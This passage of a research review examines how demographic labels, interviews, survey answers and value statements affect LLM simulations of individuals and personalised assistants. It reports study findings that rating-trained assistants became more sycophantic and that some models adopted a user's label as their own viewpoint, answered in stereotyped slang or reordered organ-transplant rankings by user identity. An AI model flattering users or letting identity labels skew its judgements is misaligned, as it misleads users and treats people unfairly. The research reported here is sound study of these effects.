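The nine-point lead therefore combines questions about people's lives with questions about their opinions, so a better grasp of what people value can't explain all of it. Some of the implied opinions also came from people's descriptions of their own politics. In one case, a view on the death penalty was inferred from the person calling herself very liberal on almost everything. An ideology label would have given the model much the same information.

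The interview still outperformed the labels by about five points on questions that the transcript neither answered nor clearly implied. The researchers don't know why. A long conversation may contain many weak hints that are useful together, which a model labelling one answer at a time would miss.

The survey profiles had a similar advantage. Of the answers the model had to predict, 54.8% were stated or implied in the person's other survey answers, but only 5.5% were stated outright.

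### A paragraph in the person's own words

A self-written description is the closest thing in this study to what a real user might type into a profile. Participants wrote a short paragraph about themselves, as if to a stranger, covering their background, personality and demographics. One was by a 20-year-old New Yorker who likes sports, nature, travel and new restaurants and loves spending time with family.

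On the survey, these paragraphs did no better than labels in any version. On personality, they had a clear advantage in the first version, with a normalised correlation of 0.75 against 0.55 for labels. That makes sense, since the instructions asked people to describe their personality. But the advantage has shrunk. With Claude Opus 5.5, the average error on a personality trait, scored from 1 to 5, was 0.625 points with paragraphs and 0.648 with labels, which was not a statistically significant difference.

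Paragraphs improved predictions for some traits but not others. With GPT-4o, they reduced the error on openness, which covers curiosity and imagination, from 0.79 to 0.59. People mention hobbies and travel when they introduce themselves, and these are good clues to openness. On agreeableness and conscientiousness, paragraphs did worse than labels, perhaps because nearly everyone describes themselves to strangers as friendly and responsible.

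This is a poor test of value statements. Nobody asked the participants what they believed was right or what mattered most to them, and the New Yorker's paragraph doesn't indicate his or her views on abortion or taxes. But the labels included ideology and party, so a paragraph that matched them without necessarily mentioning politics may have contained a lot of other information. A better experiment would have asked for the same number of words about the person's values.

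### Where the interview made no difference

In the economic games, players decide, for example, how much of $5 to share with a stranger or whether to cooperate with a partner who might not. The first version of the study found no significant difference in prediction error between profiles in these games. The result was similar with Claude Opus 5.5, whose average error on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.274 with labels, 0.285 with interviews and 0.287 with survey answers. Measured by correlation, the longer profiles did slightly worse than the labels.

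The transcripts contained little that could have helped. No one said in them how they would play, and Claude Opus 5.5 found a basis for guessing in only 5.5% of cases. People may also play differently from one week to the next. The study included no direct question about general values such as generosity, which might seem relevant to sharing $5.

The profile also mattered little for the average results of the five experiments. The correlation between GPT-4o's predicted effect sizes and the real ones was 0.98 with interviews and 0.93 with labels, a negligible difference with only five experiments. GPT-4o greatly exaggerated the effects with every profile. In an experiment on fairness, for example, the real effect was 0.40 standard deviations, but GPT-4o predicted 1.34 with interviews and 1.37 with labels.

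### Gaps between groups

Interviews might help most with people whom labels describe badly. To test this, Park and colleagues measured the gap in survey accuracy between the ideological groups that the model predicted best and worst. In the first version, the gap was 12.35 percentage points with labels and 7.85 with interviews.

With Claude Opus 5.5, the gap was already down to 7.9 points when the profile consisted of labels. It was 6.9 points with the interview, which is not a significant improvement, and 4.5 with survey answers. The gap was widest with the self-written paragraphs, at 10.3 points, which fits the idea that many of them left politics out.

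The pattern was reversed for race, where the gap was 1.8 points with labels and 3.6 with interviews. The larger gap does not necessarily indicate harm, because participants' own consistency differed by 3.7 points between racial groups. If one group changes its answers more often, a model that predicts every group equally well relative to its consistency will still match that group's answers less often. A small gap can also come from predicting every group equally badly.

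### Digital twins built from 500 answers

In this field, a digital twin is a simulation of one person built from that person's own data. The main public dataset for building them is *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), for which 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions in four sessions that took about two and a half hours in total. The questions cover 14 demographic items (including party and ideology), personality, reasoning ability, and preferences about money and risk. Several of the personality questionnaires, such as those on environmental values and on individualism and collectivism, are close to value statements.

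The twins' accuracy on questions held back from their profiles was about 72%, against 81.7% for people repeating their own answers. The ratio of 0.88 looks as good as Park and colleagues' 0.85, but the two accuracies mean different things. Here, a near miss earns partial credit:

accuracy = 1 − (distance between the two answers) / (range of the scale)

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. Park and colleagues would have counted the twin's answer as wrong. Toubia and colleagues also didn't test a profile made of labels alone, so their result can't show what the rest of the profile added.

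Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from sharing misinformation to algorithms that screen job applicants. GPT-4.1, acting as each person's twin, then answered the same questions.

| Profile | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
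| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 labels, including politics | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full profile, about 128,000 characters of personal information, did not significantly improve accuracy over 14 labels. Its correlation was higher, but still low at 0.197. Squaring the correlations gives a rough estimate of the variance explained, about 4% with the full profile and 2% with the labels.

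Correlation and accuracy can give different results because correlation, like the R² in Hu and Collier's experiment, ignores a general tendency to answer too high or too low. Peng and colleagues imagine two people with similar labels who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. With labels only, the model predicts 3 for both and is one point off each time. With full profiles, it predicts 3 and 5, which are still one point off but correctly show which person feels less in control. Something similar happened with their real question on lack of control, where the correlation rose from 0.105 to 0.555 while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

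Which measure matters depends on the use. A researcher who wants to know who is more likely to buy a product needs predictions that rank people correctly, while an assistant predicting whether one user would accept a risk needs the predicted level itself to be accurate.

The twins' answers were also closer to those the model gave with only labels or no profile than to the real person's. On a scale from 0 to 1, they differed on average by 0.132 from the label-only answers, 0.175 from the no-profile answers, and 0.252 from the real person's. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro didn't do better overall, and a summary about a tenth as long as the full profile worked about equally well.

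### When personas grow more alike

Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that adding detail to personas made them less distinct inside several open models. They started with personas that had only an age and a gender, then added education, a decision-making style and a personal background. Each persona answered the same questions about tastes and attitudes, and the researchers averaged the model's internal activations over the answers to get one point per persona. In a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, the average distance between these points fell from 14.38 for the simplest personas to 5.90 for the most detailed. Further tests suggested that longer prompts alone did not cause the drop.

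A larger distance between two personas isn't necessarily better, though, because the model may be exaggerating the difference between them, as GPT-4 did with its caricatures. If real 25-year-olds and 65-year-olds have similar tastes, a smaller distance could even be an improvement. The finding shows that extra attributes weaken the influence of the first ones, but we would need a comparison with real people to tell whether that is bad.

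In the researchers' marketing comparison, personas with only age and gender predicted people's responses with 61.8% accuracy. "Ideal customer profiles", which add interests, attitudes and habits, reached 52.7% when a model wrote them and 50.7% when experts did. But these profiles describe the buyer a company has in mind, so the added detail may have been wrong for the people whose responses the model had to predict.

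Park and colleagues' interviews differ from a longer list of invented attributes mainly because they add facts about the person being simulated, while the list only gives the model more to act out. Real facts don't guarantee variety, since Peng and colleagues' twins contained them and still varied too little. But the twins' correlation with real people rose, so the facts did make them differ from each other in roughly the right ways.

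### Why interviews helped in one study and 500 answers barely did in another

The studies disagree partly because they calculate correlations differently. Park and colleagues' correlations for personality and the games compare one person's scores across five traits or five games, while Peng and colleagues' compare different people on one question. A correlation across one person's scores can be high even when the model has no information about that person, as in Zhong and colleagues' study, because most people score higher on some traits, such as agreeableness, than on others, such as neuroticism.

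Partial credit also makes gains look smaller. Dividing Park and colleagues' personality errors by 4, the range of the scale, and subtracting the result from 1 converts them to the accuracy measure used for the twins. Claude Opus 5.5 then scores 0.838 with labels, 0.859 with interviews and about 0.877 with survey answers. These gains of two to four points are smaller than the nine-point gain in exact matches on the survey. They are still at least ten times the 0.002 gain that Peng and colleagues found, so the measure explains only part of the gap between the two studies.

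Long profiles also seem to help more with predicting what people think and how they see themselves than with predicting what they do in an unfamiliar task. In the same units, Park and colleagues' result for the economic games is 0.726 with labels and 0.715 with interviews, which is as disappointing as any result in the twin studies. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites a similar finding from Psych-201, a benchmark of human behaviour, on which giving an ordinary chat model a persona did not improve predictions for individuals. Peng and colleagues' outcomes include many unfamiliar tasks, such as rating the creativity of ideas, and the correlation was lower where people had a reason to give the socially acceptable answer.

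The most likely explanation for much of the rest is how closely the profiles related to the questions. Park and colleagues predicted social attitudes from a conversation about people's lives and society, or from other answers to the same survey. Peng and colleagues asked about new subjects, such as online targeting and hidden fees, but used profiles full of personality scales and reasoning tests. Their full profiles did so well on lack of control, which is one of the few outcomes with an obvious match in the profiles. The profiles included 21 questions about anxiety and 22 about depression, both of which plausibly go with feeling powerless. This explanation is an inference, since neither team varied closeness alone, but it fits Fröhling and colleagues' finding that well-chosen items worked better than poorly chosen ones.

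Park and colleagues' longer profiles did well on a survey with many political questions, while Peng and colleagues found lower correlations for their twins on political outcomes than on others. This may be because the twins' profiles contained little about politics beyond party and ideology, which the 14 labels already included. Only about ten of the 500 questions in those profiles ask for the person's own view on a policy.

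Park and colleagues accept that more self-description isn't always worth collecting, such as an interview about fashion when the task is about exercise. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) builds on the same idea with the Twin-2K-500 data. To predict which products people would buy at which prices, its method learns which survey answers to use, when to use them, and whether each should raise or lower the prediction.

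Profiles can also improve when their writer gets feedback. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026), a small model described a user from one conversation with an AI assistant, and a simulator used the description to play that user. Other models compared the simulated conversation with the real one and suggested changes to the description. Over ten rounds, the average faithfulness rating rose from 3.41 to 6.10 out of 10.

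That test is partly circular, because the description came from the conversation the simulator had to reproduce. But descriptions from a model trained on these corrections also made simulated users more faithful on new tasks and more varied. The descriptions covered how the person makes requests and reacts to replies, which is much closer to the behaviour being simulated than the person's age or job is.

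## User profiles in assistants: predicting a person and serving them

Most experiments with profiles score a model on whether it gives the answer a particular person would give. But an assistant's users want information, advice or help, and rarely want their own opinions repeated to them. A profile that improves predictions may therefore not improve the assistant's answers, and may make them worse.

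### A religious label and a medical question

Suppose a user's profile lists her as Catholic, and she asks how likely IVF is to work at 38 and what the risks are. The Catholic Church opposes IVF, so the label is some evidence of her opinion. If 40% of Catholics in her country think IVF is wrong, compared with 15% of everyone else (invented figures), a model predicting her answer to a survey question about IVF should use the label.

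But the success rate and risks of IVF don't depend on what she believes. Before adding a moral caution, the assistant would need to know that she objects to IVF and that she wants a medical answer to reflect this. If half of the Catholics who object would want that, the adapted answer suits 20% of Catholic users and gives the other 80% something they didn't ask for. Wrongly adapting an answer can also do more harm than wrongly leaving it plain, because a user can still ask about Church teaching after a plain medical answer but may never find out about a treatment that an adapted answer left out.

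Even if the assistant knew her opinion for certain, it wouldn't know how best to answer her. She may think IVF is wrong and be asking for her sister, or she may be changing her mind. Her religion matters a great deal if she asks which fertility treatments her Church accepts, but in that case her question already makes it relevant.

People also differ in whether they want an assistant to share their values. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to rate how important this was on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 54, and answers varied widely, whereas factual accuracy averaged nearly 90 and most people agreed on its importance. One therefore can't tell from a statement of someone's values whether they want those values to shape the answers they get.

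### What preference datasets put in their profiles

PRISM, the collection of chatbot conversations that Sorensen and colleagues used, records facts about each participant, including age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, English proficiency and country of residence. Participants also described their own values and guiding principles, rated the importance of qualities such as creativity and safety, and set out the service they wanted in a short "constitution" saying how an AI should behave.

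*PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) uses profiles of 1,586 invented Americans. The researchers sampled demographic details from US census records, then added personality scores, core values, quirks and mannerisms, and had GPT-4 fill in open-ended details such as lifestyle. They warn that a model that can predict people's choices can't necessarily write replies that suit them.

PERSONA's preferences are invented too. GPT-4 answered each question without a profile and then rewrote the answer to fit the persona, and the dataset treats the rewrite as the persona's preferred answer. A model playing the persona chose the rewrite 96% of the time, but this mostly shows that models predict such a person's preferences consistently. Eighty people who took part in a check also played the personas, so their agreement with GPT-4 could reflect shared stereotypes.

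Other datasets use demographics more cautiously. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) starts from census-based personas but treats their attributes only as background for daily routines and language, not as the person's true preferences. *PLURAL* (2026) builds its training data from answers to values surveys. In a test on India, this data worked better than data from a large collection of invented personas. That result supports starting from real answers, but the test did not directly compare values with demographics.

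### Which fields help to predict preferences

Few studies test profile fields separately. Castricato and colleagues added one attribute at a time to small personas and measured how much GPT-4's simulated preferences changed. No single attribute dominated, but the test did not check whether the simulated preferences matched those of real people. *Aplaud* (2026) found that removing profiles made every method it tested less accurate, but its profiles combined demographics with ten answers about attitudes and preferences, so either part could explain the loss.

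On PRISM, profiles have helped little beyond the small, uncertain gains that Sorensen and colleagues found. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 ratings from 1,396 PRISM participants. Personal information improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what people generally like improved them by 1.11 points.

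People who had asked for shorter answers, even in an earlier conversation, gave length less weight in their ratings, and people who had asked for longer answers gave it more. But their ratings of abstract priorities did not predict the weight they gave to length. Almost anyone would say that accuracy matters, whereas "keep it short" is an instruction an assistant can follow.

Part of the problem may be that models make little use of the profiles they get. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment and Multi-Perspective* (2026) had a model label which of two replies a user would prefer, once with each of two kinds of profile. The labels were identical for 87.2% of the pairs, and training on them did not help predict PRISM users' choices.

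The best test of whether profiles improve service is *PRISM-X*, in which Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years. Each participant talked to four versions of Llama 3.1 without knowing which was which. The table shows how often people preferred each version's first reply.

| Version | Preferred |
|---|---|
| Trained on ratings, with a separate component for each person | 31.8% |
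| Trained on everyone's ratings together | 28.5% |
| Standard model with a profile in the prompt | 17.7% |
| Standard model without a profile | 22.0% |

People were less likely to choose a reply when the prompt included a profile. Much of this was because these replies were shorter and people preferred longer ones. The models were also small by current standards, so a stronger assistant might use a profile better.

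Half of the participants had a profile containing only demographics, and the other half had one that also included a summary of their stated preferences and past conversations. The two kinds won about equally often, but conversations with the summaries had an average rating of 59 out of 100, compared with 52 for demographics alone, so the extra content may have helped.

The researchers also had GPT-4o play each participant, using the person's demographics, description of values and constitution. Given the participant's own conversations with the four versions, it picked the person's favourite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite in 68.8% of cases. Even a profile that includes what someone wants from an AI predicts only weakly which answer they will like.

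### The same label in a system message and a user message

Developers often put profiles in the system message, instructions that come before the conversation and that users usually can't see. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a label has a different effect there than in the user's message. The study used six commercial models, all now superseded, and 50 descriptors covering race, politics, religion, trade union membership, health, and sex and sexual orientation.

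In one condition, the system message told the model that it was talking to, for example, a Christian. In another, the user wrote "I am a Christian". The model then wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups for every kind of user. A sentiment classifier scored how negative each description was.

For each group described, the range is the highest negativity score across users minus the lowest. If a model's description of centrists scored highest for socialist users, at 0.7, and lowest for some other users, at 0.1, the range would be 0.6. The table shows how much larger the average range was when the label was in the system message.

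| Company | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku and Sonnet) | 0.227 | 0.335 |
| Google (Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B and Pro) | 0.062 | 0.197 |
| OpenAI (GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o) | −0.003 | 0.127 |

Five of the six models varied their descriptions more when the label was in the system message, and the difference was larger in each company's larger model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accused centrists of preserving inequality when the system message labeled the user a socialist, and of lacking courage when the label was nationalist. When the same labels came from the user, it gave both users nearly the same neutral description.

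The label's position may not be the main cause. The system message also included an instruction to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", which the user's message lacked. A fairer test would use the same words in both places. Some models replied as if they were living with a chronic condition themselves. The experiment does show that a label combined with an instruction like this can lead the assistant to adopt a fact about the user as its own point of view.

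The labels also affected decisions about other people. In 40 scenarios, such as allocating organs for transplant, the user asked for help ranking four cases. The researchers compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs)

When the system message labeled the user as Black, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered the transplant question in imitation slang and ranked the cases A, C, B, D. When the label was in the user's message instead, the model wrote standard English and ranked them A, B, C, D. Only one of the six pairs of cases changed order, so Kendall's tau between the two rankings is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. In five of the six models, rankings differed more from those given without a label when the label was in the system message than when it was in the user's message.

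Neumann and colleagues also described users by what members of a group supposedly like, do and value, without naming the group. For the Claude models, this roughly halved the extra variation in descriptions that came from using the system message. But in most models, these descriptions moved the rankings further from the original than explicit labels did. The descriptions were stereotypes, so statements from real people might have a different effect.

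### Whether a profile affects only what it should

A fact in a profile can also affect unrelated choices. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, described simulated users as comfortable with risk or cautious, then had models choose between a bright orange phone case and a grey one. If the model picks orange with 70% probability for the risk-taker and 40% for the cautious user, the shift is 0.30. The researchers counted shifts above 0.15.

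A shift isn't necessarily wrong if the profile leaves out colour, because real risk-takers may like brighter colours. The researchers therefore added a sentence stating either a colour preference or that the user had none. They tested five open models on 477 invented decision settings, which also included a second pair of traits, attitude to waiting and taste in sounds. At most 3.6% of the settings had a shift above the threshold when the added sentence stated a preference, compared with 37.7% to 76.3%, depending on the model, when it stated that the user had none.

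In a simulated investment task, putting irrelevant colour labels on the funds' brochures changed the measured effect of risk attitude by 25.5 percentage points, even though the models correctly reported that the user had no colour preference.

Conversely, stating that a user liked muted colours made some models choose fewer risky options. The researchers removed most of the unwanted influence by stopping the model from using the risk description while it compared the options, but this also weakened the description's intended effect.

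These experiments simulated users' choices and did not test advice to users, but they suggest that a religious label may influence an unrelated answer even when the profile includes "the user has no preference about this." Leaving the label out of the prompt for an unrelated question would be safer.

Developers could test each item in a profile for unwanted effects, but the results may not hold for another model. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much 57 attributes changed the answers of seven small open models before and after training. They called the change in an attribute's influence its gain. If mentioning a user's risk tolerance shifts a model's answer twice as much after training as before, the gain is 2.

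The first stage of OLMo-3's training strengthened the influence of profile attributes in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but weakened the influence of gender in all three tasks. Training therefore did not simply make the model more responsive to everything in a profile, as a single gain for all attributes would imply. Still, estimating a separate gain for each attribute significantly improved predictions on new questions in only two of the seven models, and those improvements were modest.

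The pattern of gains in one model did little to predict the gains in another. Even after the researchers adjusted for overall strength, patterns taken from another model predicted worse than a single shared gain in 40 of 42 transfers. Rewording the prompt also made existing patterns less useful, while changing its examples often did little harm. A developer who updates the model or rewrites the profile would therefore need to repeat the tests.

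As in Beck and colleagues' experiments, a stronger response to a profile isn't evidence that a model understands people better. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison with human surveys, the trained models responded more strongly to profiles but sometimes matched people's answers less well. Making the models' predictions less confident removed most of this decline, but they still made mistakes about which groups were more likely to agree.

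### Demographic facts that change the right answer

Some demographic facts belong in an assistant's profile because they change which answer is correct, even though demographic labels have predicted new annotators' ratings poorly. The safety of a medicine can depend on whether the user is pregnant, and a tenant's rights depend on where they live. A user with limited English may need simpler wording or another language, and a ten-year-old who asks about fireworks needs a different answer than an adult would.

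None of these uses requires a guess about opinions. A useful test is whether a competent professional would ask for the fact before answering. A doctor would ask about pregnancy before recommending a painkiller, and a housing adviser would ask where the flat is. Neither would normally need to know the person's ethnicity or how they vote.

An assistant can use the same fact about a user well or badly. Knowing that a user is 75 may help it warn about a drug's side effects, but may also lead it to assume that the user doesn't know how to use a phone. Country of residence determines which laws apply, but the assistant may also use it to guess the user's attitude to women's rights. The risks of using labels also differ between groups, since naming some groups, including Black people, moved many models' judgements further from those of the group's members.

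Privacy is another reason to keep these facts out. EU data-protection law gives special protection to information about health, religion, ethnicity, political opinions and sexual orientation. An assistant with memory can collect such information without asking for it, because a user who mentions a mosque or a prescription gives strong clues about their religion or health. If the assistant stores its guess as a label, the user may not know that the label exists or whether it is correct.

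People are also less comfortable with demographic personalisation than with instructions they write themselves. Kirk, Liu and colleagues asked participants how useful and comfortable each method seemed and how much control it left them. On a scale from 0 to 100, acceptability averaged about 76 for written instructions, 61 for demographics and 50 for psychological characteristics.

One compromise is to store a fact but use it only when it is relevant to the question. Castricato and colleagues had models summarise the relevant parts of a persona before answering. This method scored higher than the others they tried when a language model judged the answers. The summaries left out age and lifestyle most often, which is sensible for a question about politics but could be dangerous for one about medicine. Smaller models were inconsistent when Fröhling and colleagues asked them to choose relevant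 survey items, so developers might do better to set fixed rules for facts that affect safety.

### What value statements cost

A good value statement takes thought to write. PRISM participants spent an average of 70 minutes on the survey and conversations together, and were paid £9 an hour, or about £10.50 each. Few users would spend that long setting up an assistant. A short form is easier to fill in, but its abstract questions may produce the kind of priorities that Chen and colleagues found to be of little use in predicting which answers people liked.

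Statements can also go out of date. When participants in *PRISM-X* saw the instructions for AI that they had written about 22 months earlier, 92% agreed that the instructions still reflected their preferences. But it is easy to agree with one's own words, and 47% made changes when they had the chance. The paper's categories of edits include new exceptions and rules for particular situations. These results concern what people want from an AI, and their moral or political values may be more or less stable.

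Value statements don't solve the privacy problem either. "My faith guides every decision I make" reveals that someone is religious almost as clearly as a label does, and a detailed account of someone's beliefs may reveal much more than their age and gender.

The most serious drawback may be that the assistant starts to repeat the user's views. If a user's profile includes distrust of large companies, the assistant could present every corporate decision as suspicious. The user might enjoy this and rate the answers highly while learning less than they would from a balanced account.

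Training on users' ratings can make this worse. In *PRISM-X*, both versions trained on ratings became more sycophantic (too ready to agree and flatter), scoring half a point higher on a ten-point scale. Participants gave higher ratings to more sycophantic conversations, even after the researchers accounted for length. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues had already warned that people's preferences can conflict with their interests.

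A profile can reduce this risk by including instructions for how the assistant should use the person's values. Someone who cares about personal freedom might want help finding a school that shares this value, but might also want to hear the strongest case for compulsory vaccination. A model could use "Personal freedom matters a great deal to me" to help predict this person's view on vaccination. Adding "Tell me when the evidence is against me" would barely improve that prediction, but it would help an assistant give them a better answer.
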